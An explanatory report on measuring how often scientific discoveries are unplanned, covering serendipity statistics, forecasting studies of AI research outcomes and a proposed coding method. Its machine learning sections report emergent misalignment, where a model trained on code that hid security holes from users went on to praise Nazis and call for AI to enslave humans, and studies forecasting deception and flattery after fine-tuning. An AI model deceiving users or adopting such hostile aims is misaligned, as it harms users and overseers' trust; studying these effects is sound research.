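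These error rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for the lists of major discoveries. For the NIH comparison, however, they can be calculated from Aslan and colleagues' hand check of 38 papers. The experts found a new disease in 22 of the papers, and the program had identified 18 of these, a sensitivity of 0.82. It had correctly classified 15 of the 16 papers without a new disease, a specificity of 0.94. The formula raises the program's 50 per cent to 58 per cent, which necessarily matches the experts' figure because the error rates come from the same 38 papers.

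If the same error rates applied to the main sample, the share of papers with at least one new category would rise from 70 to 84 per cent. Aslan and colleagues' correction lowers it to 66 per cent because it doesn't restore the categories that the program missed. The 84 per cent is not a better estimate, because the hand check covered only diseases and, with 22 papers, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. It is still uncertain whether 70 per cent is too high or too low.

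### From the share of discoveries to the yield of research

Whether unplanned research is a good use of money depends on how many discoveries it produces per unit of effort. Even a perfect measure of the share of discoveries that were unplanned wouldn't show this, because it doesn't account for how much effort went into unplanned research.

Let s be the unplanned share of discoveries and e the share of effort, in money or time, that went into unplanned work. If there were D discoveries and the total effort was E, unplanned work produced sD discoveries from eE of effort, a yield of sD/eE. Planned work had a yield of (1 − s)D/(1 − e)E. When the first yield is divided by the second, D and E cancel out:

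relative yield = [s/(1 − s)] ÷ [e/(1 − e)]

Each bracket is an odds, meaning a share divided by one minus that share. The relative yield is the odds of the unplanned share divided by the odds of the effort share. A value of 2 means that unplanned work produced twice as many discoveries per unit of effort as planned work.

Krauss's unplanned share of one in six gives odds of 0.2. If 10 per cent of effort was exploratory, the odds for effort are 0.11 and the relative yield is 1.8. If 30 per cent was exploratory, the odds for effort are 0.43 and the relative yield is 0.47. The same unplanned share is compatible with exploratory work being nearly twice as productive as planned work or about half as productive. The two are equally productive if exploratory work's share of effort is also one in six.

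| Unplanned share of discoveries | Relative yield if 10% of effort was exploratory | If 30% was | If 50% was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% (Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| One in six (*Predictable serendipity*) | 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 58% (Schindler) | 12 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

None of the three studies in this table estimated the effort share. It would be hard to estimate because scientists may do exploratory work on the side during a project with a set goal, and accounts seldom separate the two.

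More fundamentally, putting the published shares into the formula assumes that unplanned discoveries come from unplanned work, but many come from planned work. Sildenafil's effect on erections, for example, was an unplanned discovery from a programme to develop an angina drug.

Comparing open-ended projects with targeted ones requires knowing which kind of project each discovery came from. Suppose 20 of 120 discoveries were unplanned, and 15 of those 20 came from targeted projects, as did all 100 planned ones. Open-ended projects then produced five discoveries. If they received 10 per cent of the effort, their yield per unit of effort was 0.39 times that of targeted projects. Using the unplanned share instead would give 1.8, because it counts the 15 unplanned discoveries from targeted projects as if they came from open-ended ones.

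Two studies allow a rough estimate of relative yield for published papers, because they cover both highly cited and ordinary ones. With ordinary papers as a proxy for effort, the formula estimates how much more likely a paper was to reach the top 1 per cent if its research departed from the plan. In Nagaoka and colleagues' American sample, 49 per cent of highly cited papers and 42 per cent of ordinary ones answered a question the researchers had not originally posed, which gives a relative yield of 1.3. The Japanese figures, 75 and 65 per cent, give 1.6.

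A broader measure, which counts papers where either the research process or the main result departed from the plan, gives similar results. Both went as planned for 17 per cent of ordinary papers in each country, compared with 14 per cent of highly cited papers in the United States and 11 per cent in Japan. Papers that departed from the plan therefore had a relative yield of 1.3 in the United States and 1.7 in Japan.

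Some of this advantage probably comes from project size. Projects behind highly cited papers had a median budget about five times that of the others in Japan and 1.8 times in the United States. A larger project has more opportunities to depart from its plan and more money to do influential work. The survey also leaves out projects that departed from their plan and never produced a paper.

In Aslan and colleagues' data, papers with a new topic had almost no advantage. Restricting the sample to highly cited papers changed the results by at most 1.4 per cent, so the relative yield of a paper with a new topic was between about 0.9 and 1.1.

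A funder also needs to know what the next grant will produce, which an average yield doesn't show. Extra money would go to weaker unplanned observations if scientists are already pursuing the most promising ones, but it could support good leads if they have had to drop some for lack of funds. Azoulay and colleagues' estimate of the patents from an extra $10 million and the library study's estimate of the effect of extra chance encounters are closer to what a funder needs, although neither measures major discoveries.

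A study that starts with a known number of attempts avoids the problem of missing failures. Nishikawa-Pacher (2022), in *Measuring serendipity with altmetrics and randomness*, proposes a Twitter bot that recommends scientific papers at random and records how users react. The bot's operator would know how many papers it had recommended, and so could calculate the rate of reactions per recommendation. But a reaction on social media doesn't show that a paper led to a discovery.

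### What each side in the funding debate can conclude

Supporters of undirected research can say that every method has found some discoveries or results that departed from a plan. A funder that cancelled any project as soon as it left its plan would therefore lose some of them. But the counts don't show that undirected research leads to more discoveries than directed research would with the same money.

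Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues go further than their data allow. They write that about 24 per cent of drugs might never have been discovered without the researchers' curiosity and sagacity, and conclude that scientists need freedom to choose their direction. But 53 of the 84 original drugs turned out to help with a different condition from the one they were developed for, so by the study's own definition those drugs came from work with a set goal. They also made no comparison with laboratories where scientists had less freedom.

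Most of the major discoveries on Krauss's list had no reported accident, and 87 per cent of the papers from NIH grants shared at least one topic with their grant. Supporters of targeted research can cite these findings, but can't conclude from them that planning is more productive. If planned work produced 83 per cent of discoveries but used 90 per cent of the effort, it produced fewer discoveries per unit of effort than unplanned work did.

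A planned discovery also does not show that a funder should do the planning, as Kilgore wanted. If a scientist picks a problem, makes a plan and succeeds, the discovery counts as planned, but it is also what Bush hoped for. Researchers would have to split the unplanned share by who set the goal before it could support either man's position.

Aslan and colleagues' comparison of targeted calls with open competitions is more relevant to the question of who should choose research topics, and it does not support the claim that targeting prevents spillovers. They also cite a 2020 study by Myers, which found that targeted grants produced papers at three times the rate of grants that scientists proposed themselves. This is weak evidence that targeting leads to more discoveries, because the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of discoveries.

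People who disagree about how often discoveries are unplanned can still agree that scientists should be able to follow up a surprise. The Scientist's *Can Science Still Afford Serendipity* reports a proposal for small grants to pursue unexpected observations outside a scientist's main grant. The laboratory recordings give some idea of what such grants might produce. Of the 154 unexpected results that scientists followed up, 84 recurred, and the scientists gave a theoretical explanation for 51 of those instead of blaming the method. About one in three follow-ups ended with a new or revised explanation, though not necessarily a correct or important one.

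An experiment could test this more directly. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests that funders compare traditionally funded research with research in which scientists are encouraged to "follow the story" wherever it leads. If funders assigned grants to the two groups at random, they would know how much effort went into each and could count the failures, without having to decide whether any discovery was planned.

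The experiment would have to be large, because important papers are rare. If 1 per cent of papers from traditional grants reached the top 1 per cent by citations, and flexible funding raised this to 1.3 per cent, each group would need about 20,000 papers for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 14 papers per grant, the average in Aslan and colleagues' sample, each group would need about 1,400 grants. In practice it would need more, because papers from the same grant tend to succeed or fail together.

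## What is known about deep learning and alignment discoveries

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what share of machine learning discoveries were unplanned. A limited search covering serendipity, accidental discovery and surveys of machine learning researchers found none. The search did not cover authors' retrospectives or the talks they give when a conference honours an older paper, so an informal count may exist there.

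The closest published figure comes from Nagaoka's survey of papers from 2001 to 2006, in which 61 per cent of computer scientists reported serendipity. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and underlies most current AI, became the dominant approach only in the following decade. Most research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, is also more recent than the survey.

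### Collections that answer a different question

Researchers have sorted large numbers of machine learning papers, but not by whether the work was planned. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) analysed 1,947 papers submitted from 2021 to 2025 to three of the field's main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found 15 patterns in their ideas. Unlike a list of discoveries, the collection includes rejected papers, which often followed the same patterns as accepted ones. But the patterns are reusable strategies, and a coder cannot tell from a paper's strategy whether its authors were looking for what they found.

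For alignment, the closest study is *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong post. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and had a language model score, against written rules, how far each result depended on access to the most capable AI models of its time. Of the 477 items with enough evidence to score, 13 (2.7 per cent) could not have been done without such access. Among the most cited quarter, the share was 7.3 per cent. The same list and method could be used to classify whether each result was planned, but nobody has done so.

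*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 first-hand anecdotes, from the work of more than 100 researchers, in which AI systems found solutions that astonished the people who built them. The anecdotes were chosen for being surprising, and there is no total to divide them by, so they can't show how often such surprises happen. Dharna and colleagues also note that researchers seldom document these episodes and mostly pass them on as cautionary tales or jokes. If so, a count based on published papers would miss many of them.

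An AI system's surprising behaviour is also different from an unplanned discovery. Owain Evans, who directs the AI safety nonprofit Truthful AI (and is not the Evans who measured surprise in scientific papers), gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The AI company Anthropic keeps some models that answer every request, including dangerous ones, to test what they are capable of. These models turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had not intended. If someone found this by testing for malicious tendencies, the discovery was planned even though the behaviour was not. A coder who confused the two would count almost every successful safety test as an unplanned discovery.

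### Can experts predict the results?

The best evidence on machine learning concerns only one of the four questions, whether a result was expected. Some of it comes from the discovery of emergent misalignment, which a team including Evans and his colleague Jan Betley reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned a chatbot, meaning they trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples showed an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. Afterwards the chatbot also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans.

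Evans told 80,000 Hours that the team ran "a little survey" asking people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising. People did not expect it, and Evans knew of no earlier theoretical argument for it. He did not say how many people took part or what they predicted instead. Even a large survey would show only that this one result was unexpected, because the team ran it on a finding that had already surprised them. Estimating the share of discoveries that were unexpected would require a set of results not chosen for being surprising.

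In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave researchers pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which had performed better in the paper's own tests. Twenty-five language processing researchers, most of whom had published on the topic they were judging, assessed 45 pairs in five areas, with five people on each pair. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

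The experts also agreed with one another at a rate close to chance. On average, an individual's answer matched the majority's 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a major conference. But each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their majority about 69 per cent of the time.

Wen and colleagues also give a "ceiling" for human performance by taking the most accurate expert in each area, which raises the score to 60.0 per cent. This is a poor estimate of a ceiling because they picked those experts using the same answers they scored. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number in each area, the most accurate would get about 69 per cent right.

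Language models did no better at first. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs it scored 77 per cent. On the experts' 45 pairs the trained system got 29 right, or 64.4 per cent. That is seven more than the experts, which Wen and colleagues call a large margin, but the plausible range for the system's true accuracy on such pairs runs from about 50 to 77 per cent. The result on the full set is more convincing, and shows that the record of past work can be used to predict some outcomes that GPT-4.1 at first predicted barely better than chance.

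Someone who has no idea which method will win, and guesses wrongly, has not been surprised, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of the results in Wen and colleagues' sample were unexpected. Many of these pairs probably belong with the results that Dunbar called "exploratory", for which the scientist had made no prediction. A reader could tell wrong guesses from surprises only if the experts had said how confident they were.

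### Predictions by AI models

In newer studies, AI models predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them, mainly to save computing time. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose changes to existing programs for eight tasks, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. They asked for a change that would improve the program in half the cases and one that would make it worse in the other half. In one case, the model proposed adding a second predictor and averaging the two, which cut the program's error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

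Five models then predicted the score after each of 269 changes. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82 per cent of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and the worst, Kimi K3, was right 69 per cent of the time. All five underestimated the size of the effects. When a change had a large effect, Opus 5.5's prediction was typically about 60 per cent as big. Its predictions explained 49 per cent of the variation in outcomes overall, 94 per cent for a task on abusive comments and 39 per cent for the dog breeds task.

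If a result counts as unexpected when it goes the opposite way to the prediction, 18 to 31 per cent of the same 269 results were unexpected, depending on which model made the prediction. Human forecasters would presumably differ too, but Bansal and colleagues did not include any. Many of the wrong predictions were about tiny changes, whose direction may depend on which examples happened to be in the test.

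Random variation between runs limits how predictable any experiment can be. *TasteVal* (2026), which asks models to predict an experiment's score from earlier experiments in the same project, points out that the same training program can give different scores on different runs. A result can therefore miss a prediction without anything interesting having happened. However, *MLE-World* (2026), which trained a model to predict the output of machine learning programs, found that statistics about the task alone predict many of the scores. Failures were harder to predict because a one-line change in code can produce a different error.

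People may do better when asked about whole advances instead of pairs of methods. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 AI-related events and asked whether an advance was feasible, how it would work and when it would come. People did consistently better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.65 against 0.54 on dates. But GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is far behind current models. Many of the events had also happened before the participants joined. The researchers told them to skip any event they recognised, but partial memories could still have helped.

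### A surprise can wear off

The study closest to alignment examines the same kind of effect as the insecure code result. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and tested them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattering the user. A forecaster sees the dataset and a description of the model and estimates the probability that training will make a particular misbehaviour clearly more common.

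The datasets did harm in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so a forecaster who always predicted no harm would have been right 78 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored forecasters on a set with equal numbers of both outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 48.8 per cent right and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 51.0 per cent. More than a year after the discovery of emergent misalignment, even strong models predicted which datasets would do harm about as well as guessing.

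Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that got 69.7 per cent of its predictions right. An AI agent reads the dataset and reports anything that might corrupt a model. A second step rates how consistently the data push towards the misbehaviour in question, and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model showed it before training. The formula relies almost entirely on the breadth rating.

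| Who predicted | What they predicted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts (Wen and colleagues) | Which of two ideas works better | 51% |
| Best expert in each area (Wen and colleagues) | Which of two ideas works better | 40% |
| Trained language model (Wen and colleagues) | Which of two ideas works better, same 45 pairs | 36% |
| Kimi K3 (Bansal and colleagues) | Whether a change helps or harms | 31% |
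| Claude Opus 5.5 (Bansal and colleagues) | Whether a change helps or harms | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Chen and colleagues) | Whether training causes a misbehaviour | 51% |
| Purpose-built forecaster (Chen and colleagues) | Whether training causes a misbehaviour | 30% |

A coin toss would be wrong 50 per cent of the time in every row. Averaging the rows would not give a rate of surprise for the field, because the tasks differ and the researchers chose the mix of outcomes in their test sets.

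Findings can also seem less surprising over time. *Training model to predict its own generalization*, which trains models to answer questions about what further training would do to them, lists emergent misalignment among the "less surprising" cases. The method could not be tested on really hard cases because too few known examples also occur in small models. Someone classifying discoveries today might therefore mark emergent misalignment as expected, although people asked before publication did not expect it. The relevant measure is what the field expected just before the discovery.

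All these studies also start from an already designed experiment, so they provide no evidence on the questions about targets, accidents and later uses. Such a test could not include a discovery like Jocelyn Bell's pulsars, because nobody would have known what to ask.

Evans ended the 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment* by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behaviours instead of discovering them by accident. So far, forecasting studies mostly predict when a known effect will recur, which is easier than predicting a new one.

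### Ten discoveries under the four questions

The ten discoveries below are well known in deep learning or alignment. They are coded on the same four questions as penicillin and the others, based on what the discoverers have written or said. The answer to the accident question is "no" if no accident is on record. As before, an observation counts as stray only if it fell outside what the experimenters meant to record, and the last question applies only to planned findings.

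**Emergent misalignment.** Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Truthful AI researchers found this effect while studying how much language models understand about themselves. They first trained a model on risky choices, such as preferring a 50 per cent chance of $100 to a certain $50, and it described itself as "bold". They then trained one on 6,000 examples of insecure code. When asked, it rated its code's security at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Evans recalls thinking that perhaps it really was misaligned. Betley mentioned this to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when the team tried harmless questions, it gave violent answers.

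The project was about self-knowledge, so the researchers had not set out to find this, and the result was clearly unexpected. It is harder to say whether the discovery was an accident. Betley called it "a totally accidental finding", but the low rating came in response to a question the researchers had asked on purpose. The discovery was an accident by Betley's description but not under the rule for stray observations.

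The same group later made two related findings, one of them unplanned. It set out to test whether harmless training data could also produce a malicious model, and found that it could, using 90 innocuous facts that together matched Hitler's biography. The other finding was that a model trained on about 200 examples of bird names used in the 19th century behaved as if it were living then, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. Evans told 80,000 Hours that this finding came "by accident". The researchers were trying to understand some odd earlier results.

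**Subliminal learning.** Evans and colleagues made one model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers with an obvious connection to owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then favoured owls about 60 per cent of the time. This worked well only if both models descended from the same original model. Evans says the effect makes little sense by analogy with people, which suggests that it was a surprise, but in the interview he does not say how the team came across it. The first three answers are unknown.

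Grokking is when a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then much later suddenly gets the new ones right. Will Douglas Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review in 2024 that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI were trying to teach small networks arithmetic when they accidentally left some running for days instead of hours. The accident and the surprise are clear, but whether they found something they weren't looking for depends on what counts as the discovery. They wanted a network that could do arithmetic and got one, but the finding is famous for the delay, which they weren't studying.

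**Adversarial examples** are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network misidentifies them. Christian Szegedy of Google and his co-authors described them in 2013. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, has explained in lectures that Szegedy was gradually changing pictures until the network classified them as something else, to learn which features it used to recognize each kind of object. Szegedy expected visible changes and found almost none. He had not planned to find adversarial examples, but he altered the images on purpose, so the discovery was not an accident. Battista Biggio and colleagues, who worked on computer security, published similar attacks in the same year after deliberately looking for them. As with the positron, whether the discovery is coded as planned or unplanned could depend on who gets the credit.

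**The sentiment neuron.** In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and wrote that this had surprised them. Because they were already exploring what such a network learns, only the result was unplanned.

**Residual networks.** By 2015 researchers knew that adding layers to a deep network could make it worse, even on its own training examples. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft solved this by adding shortcuts that let each group of layers learn only a correction to its input. They expected the idea to work outside image recognition too, so its later spread was also foreseen. The answers to all four questions are no. However, their paper describes the original problem as unexpected, so a coder who began the history there could answer the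 third question differently.

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, designed the Transformer, a type of neural network, for machine translation in 2017. It now underlies nearly all large language models. They had also tested it on analysing the grammar of sentences, and they ended the paper with plans to apply it to images, audio and video. They clearly foresaw uses beyond translation, though not necessarily chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people. The answer to the fourth question is disputed, and the answers to the others are no.

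In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes to measure how the models' errors change with model size, data and computing power. They found scaling laws: errors fall along a smooth, predictable curve as all three grow. A team at Baidu had reported similar curves in 2017, but it is unclear whether Kaplan's team expected the pattern to hold so regularly over such a wide range.

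**Learning from human preferences.** In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. The method worked as designed. By 2019 a team including Christiano was applying it to language models, and it later became a standard way of training chatbots. The experiments don't make clear whether they already had this use in mind in 2017, so the fourth answer is unknown.

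**Sparse autoencoders** split the activity inside a network into parts that people can interpret. Single units in a network often respond to many unrelated things. Anthropic researchers had defined this problem, and in 2022 they discussed this general approach as one of several ways to solve it. They gave up on another after finding counterexamples, and in 2023 reported that sparse autoencoders worked on a small language model. A separate group reported similar results at about the same time. The answer to all four questions is no.

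| Discovery | Unplanned target? | Accidental event? | Unexpected result? | Unforeseen use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Subliminal learning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Grokking | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment neuron | No | No | Yes | No |
| Residual networks | No | No | No | No |
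| Transformer | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Scaling laws | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Learning from human preferences | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | No | No |
| Unplanned share | 2 to 4 of 10 | 1 to 3 of 10 | 4 to 6 of 10 | 0 to 2 of 10 |

### Why the count is not an estimate

If a discovery counts as unplanned when any of its four answers is yes, between four and eight of the ten were unplanned. The range is wide because eight answers are unknown or disputed. Even if all eight were settled, the result would not be an estimate of how often such discoveries were unplanned.

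The first five discoveries are in the table because people tell them as stories of surprise or because the findings seem so strange. The other five are standard examples of deliberate work. Four or five of the first group's results were unexpected, compared with none or one of the second group's. The overall share of unexpected results mostly reflects the decision to include equal numbers of each kind.

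The evidence is also uneven. Evans has described his group's work in long interviews, and he volunteered the accident behind the bird names when the interviewer had only suggested that someone might train such a model for innocent reasons. For residual networks and sparse autoencoders, the coding above relies on technical papers, where researchers have little reason to mention luck. Some discoveries in the lower half of the table may therefore be coded "no" only because nobody has asked the researchers whether accidents played a part.

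## How an estimate for machine learning could be made

To estimate how often important machine learning discoveries were unplanned, a study could choose discoveries without looking at how they came about, and then ask the people behind each one the same questions.

### Choosing the discoveries

One possible sampling frame is the test-of-time awards at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which generally go to influential papers about ten years old. Committees pick the winners for their importance, and the people running the study don't choose them. But even if each conference honoured two papers a year, a decade of awards would supply only 60, and ICLR has given the award only since 2024. The awards also miss work that appeared elsewhere, such as residual networks, which were published at a computer vision conference, and the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which was a preprint. The ten-year delay excludes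 the Transformer, which dates from 2017, and nearly all alignment research.

Citation counts could provide a larger sample. Taking the 25 most cited papers from each year between 2012 and 2021 would give 250 cases, and choosing by year keeps the oldest papers from dominating. But researchers cite what they use, so the list would consist largely of datasets, software and training methods. People usually build tools on purpose, as Krauss found for the ten most used tools behind Nobel discoveries. The unplanned share would therefore probably be lower than on a list of findings.

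Experts could also nominate discoveries, as physicians did in Kesselheim and Avorn's study of transformative drugs. The study might ask 100 researchers to name the ten most important discoveries of the period, and keep any that at least three name. Researchers can name discoveries published in blog posts or company reports, or spread over several papers. But they will favour their own specialities and remember discoveries that come with a good story, so the invitation should ask only about importance and not mention luck.

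Each list has a different bias, so the study should report a separate share for each. If the three shares are close, the choice of list doesn't matter much.

Each discovery should be described in one sentence before anyone looks into its history. Grokking has no such agreed sentence, so people dispute what the discovery was. The sentence might be "A network can start getting new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples."

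All three lists work badly for alignment. Few of its results are settled, and a finding that seems important now may turn out to be a quirk of one generation of models. Citation counts miss many results that researchers publish only as blog posts. The field is also small, so many of the experts would nominate their own work or a colleague's. The study could ignore votes for a nominator's own team, but the experts might then agree on only a few dozen discoveries. In that case, it would be better to code all of them instead of a sample, and to repeat the exercise every few years as opinions change.

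### Collecting the records

For each discovery, a researcher would collect documents and arrange them by date. The most useful are those written before the result, because nobody could have written them to fit it. Some university projects have a grant application, like those that Aslan and colleagues compared with papers. Company teams instead write planning documents and messages, which outsiders rarely see.

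Code histories can fill some of the gaps. Programmers generally use software that records every change with its date. These records can show whether the test that produced a finding was in the original design or was added later. However, many teams publish a cleaned-up copy of their code, and its history starts on the day of release.

The first preprint is a better record of how a discovery was made than the published paper, because reviewers may have asked for a tidier account before publication. Talks come even later and, like Nobel speeches, may overstate the role of luck.

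Interviews should come last, when the researcher knows what is missing from the file. It would help to speak separately to the person who proposed the project and the person who ran the experiments. The interviewer would ask what they were trying to find out and what they expected to see, and only then whether anything happened by chance. The interviewer should ask every team every question, so that an omission is easier to interpret than it was in Campanario's study.

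### The codebook

Coders would answer each of the four questions with yes, no or unknown:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned target? | The team was pursuing a different question, or none | The team was pursuing this question |
| Accidental event? | An error, coincidence or stray observation during the project set off the finding | A team member, asked directly, describes how the finding began, and it involved none of these |
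| Unexpected result? | The team had predicted something else | The team had predicted this result, or had made no prediction |
| Unforeseen use? | The finding was planned, but the first public version does not name the use that made it important | The first public version names that use, or the finding was unplanned |

Coders should answer "unknown" whenever the file supports neither of the other answers. The ten cases above followed a less strict rule, with accidents marked "no" if none was on record. Some of those answers, such as the ones for residual networks and sparse autoencoders, would probably become "unknown" until somebody interviewed the researchers.

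The third question also needs a separate mark for teams that made no prediction, so that readers can count those cases as "yes" if they prefer. Dunbar's and Baker's figures for the same laboratory meetings differed largely because they counted such cases in different ways.

Other rules would settle earlier disputes. Coders should compare the discovery with the narrowest aim in the earliest record, because almost any finding fits a broad enough aim. They should also start the history when the team began work, so the earlier surprise about very deep networks would not make residual networks an unexpected result. The Transformer's disputed answer on unforeseen use would become "yes", since its first paper did not propose chatbots.

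The team should test the codebook on about 30 discoveries from outside the sample, rewrite the rules that cause disagreement, and then keep the rules fixed. This can improve agreement a lot. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students classify 100 political texts by whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 in a second round with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Familiarity may have helped, because the students were classifying the same texts again. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most of the recent language models that did the task also agreed better with the students in the second round, and they had no memory of the first.

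### Two people and a language model

Two people who know machine learning and did not compile the files would code each case without seeing each other's answers. The files should mix discoveries with ordinary papers and leave out citation counts and awards, although any coder would still recognise the Transformer. The study should report the coders' agreement on each question separately, based on their answers before they discussed them.

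A language model could act as a third coder, but recent evidence on this is mixed. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models on 14 classification tasks from published political science studies. On the seven tasks where the student coders agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with one another about the texts that divided the students, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people review the cases where models disagree.

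*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) has less reassuring results. The study used labels from 18 models to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than another's. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and missed real differences were more common than false ones. A researcher could make a non-existent difference look statistically significant in 94 per cent of cases by choosing among models and a few rewordings of the instructions.

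Newer models may do better, and part of the 31 per cent may come from treating the human labels as the truth when some texts have more than one defensible reading. But the two studies are consistent, because a model can agree with people on most texts and still make enough mistakes in one direction to shift an estimated share or hide a difference between groups.

Overall accuracy is a poor test of a model coder. If 20 per cent of the discoveries were unplanned, a model that labelled every discovery "planned" would be right 80 per cent of the time but would put the unplanned share at zero. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of bias in model coders, recommends measuring the errors for each class separately on a sample that people have coded. The sample needs to be large, because in a test of 100 discoveries, 20 of them unplanned, a model that found 16 of the 20 could have a true detection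 rate of anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent.

Coding a discovery is also harder than classifying a political text, because the file is long and its accounts may conflict. A model has probably read the popular version of a famous discovery during training and could answer from that. To check for this, researchers could remove the decisive document from some files. If the model still answers confidently, it isn't relying on the file.

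A model would save little work on a few hundred discoveries, because people would have to code every case anyway. It would be more useful on thousands of ordinary papers. Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to register their choice of model and instructions in advance and to report every combination they tried, which would stop them from picking the one that gave the share they wanted.

### Sample size and unknown answers

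If p is the expected share, m is the margin of error and z is 1.96 as before, the number of cases needed is roughly:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating a share near 20 per cent with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 cases. A margin of 10 points requires about 62. Fewer cases are needed if the sample covers much of the list. For a list of 400 discoveries, a random sample of 153 would give the 5-point margin.

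Comparing two groups takes more cases. If 20 per cent of discoveries in most of machine learning were unplanned and 30 per cent in alignment, the study would need about 290 discoveries from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and alignment probably doesn't have that many that experts would call major.

Unknown answers can affect an estimate more than sample size does. Suppose coders classify 150 discoveries and find 25 unplanned, 95 planned and 30 unknown. The unplanned share would be 17 per cent (25 of 150) if all the unknown cases were planned, and 37 per cent (55 of 150) if all of them were unplanned. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reporting both limits instead of forcing coders to choose. Leaving out the unknown cases gives 21 per cent, but this assumes that they resemble the others. They may differ, because researchers may have kept quiet about an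 accident, or a project may have left few records because it went smoothly.

The range of 17 to 37 per cent does not include sampling error. Applying Wilson's formula to each limit widens the range to about 12 to 45 per cent. A larger sample would reduce only the sampling error. With 300 discoveries and 60 unknowns, the limits before sampling error would still be 17 and 37 per cent. The money would be better spent on more interviews, since settling 20 of the original 30 unknowns would cut the gap between those limits from 20 points to 7. The study could then correct for coding errors using the rates measured in the pilot.

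### Ordinary papers and exploratory effort

To assess whether unplanned work makes important discoveries more likely, the study needs to measure how common such work is among projects that led to nothing important. For each discovery, researchers could draw several papers at random from the same year and subject and code them under the same rules. The comparison could include rejected ICLR submissions, since ICLR leaves them online. It would still miss projects that never became a paper.

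If 20 per cent of discoveries and 15 per cent of ordinary papers had an unplanned target, papers with unplanned targets would produce about 1.4 times as many discoveries per paper as those with planned ones. But papers are a rough measure of effort, and computing time would be a better one for machine learning. Most experiments run on shared computers that log who ran each job and how long it took, but not why. A study could message researchers at random moments and ask whether they are running their current job to test a prediction, improve a score or just explore. Answers from a few hundred researchers over several months would give an estimate of the share of computing time spent on exploration, which none of the counts of major discoveries has had.

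### Registering aims in advance

Much of this work is reconstructing what people intended, which would be unnecessary if they had written it down. At the start of a project, a team could register a short statement of the question, the result it expects and the use it has in mind. An independent archive would record the date and keep the statement private until the team publishes or a set number of years has passed. Coders could then answer three of the four questions by comparing the statement with the paper, though they would still need to ask about accidents.

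Registered projects would include failures, which lists of discoveries leave out. But nobody knows at the start which projects will matter, so many would have to be registered. If one in 100 leads to a major discovery, a sample of 62 discoveries requires about 6,200 registered projects, and a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires nearly 25,000. It could also take ten years to tell which findings were important. A funder or a conference could register this many projects, but a single research group could not.

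### Logs of AI research systems

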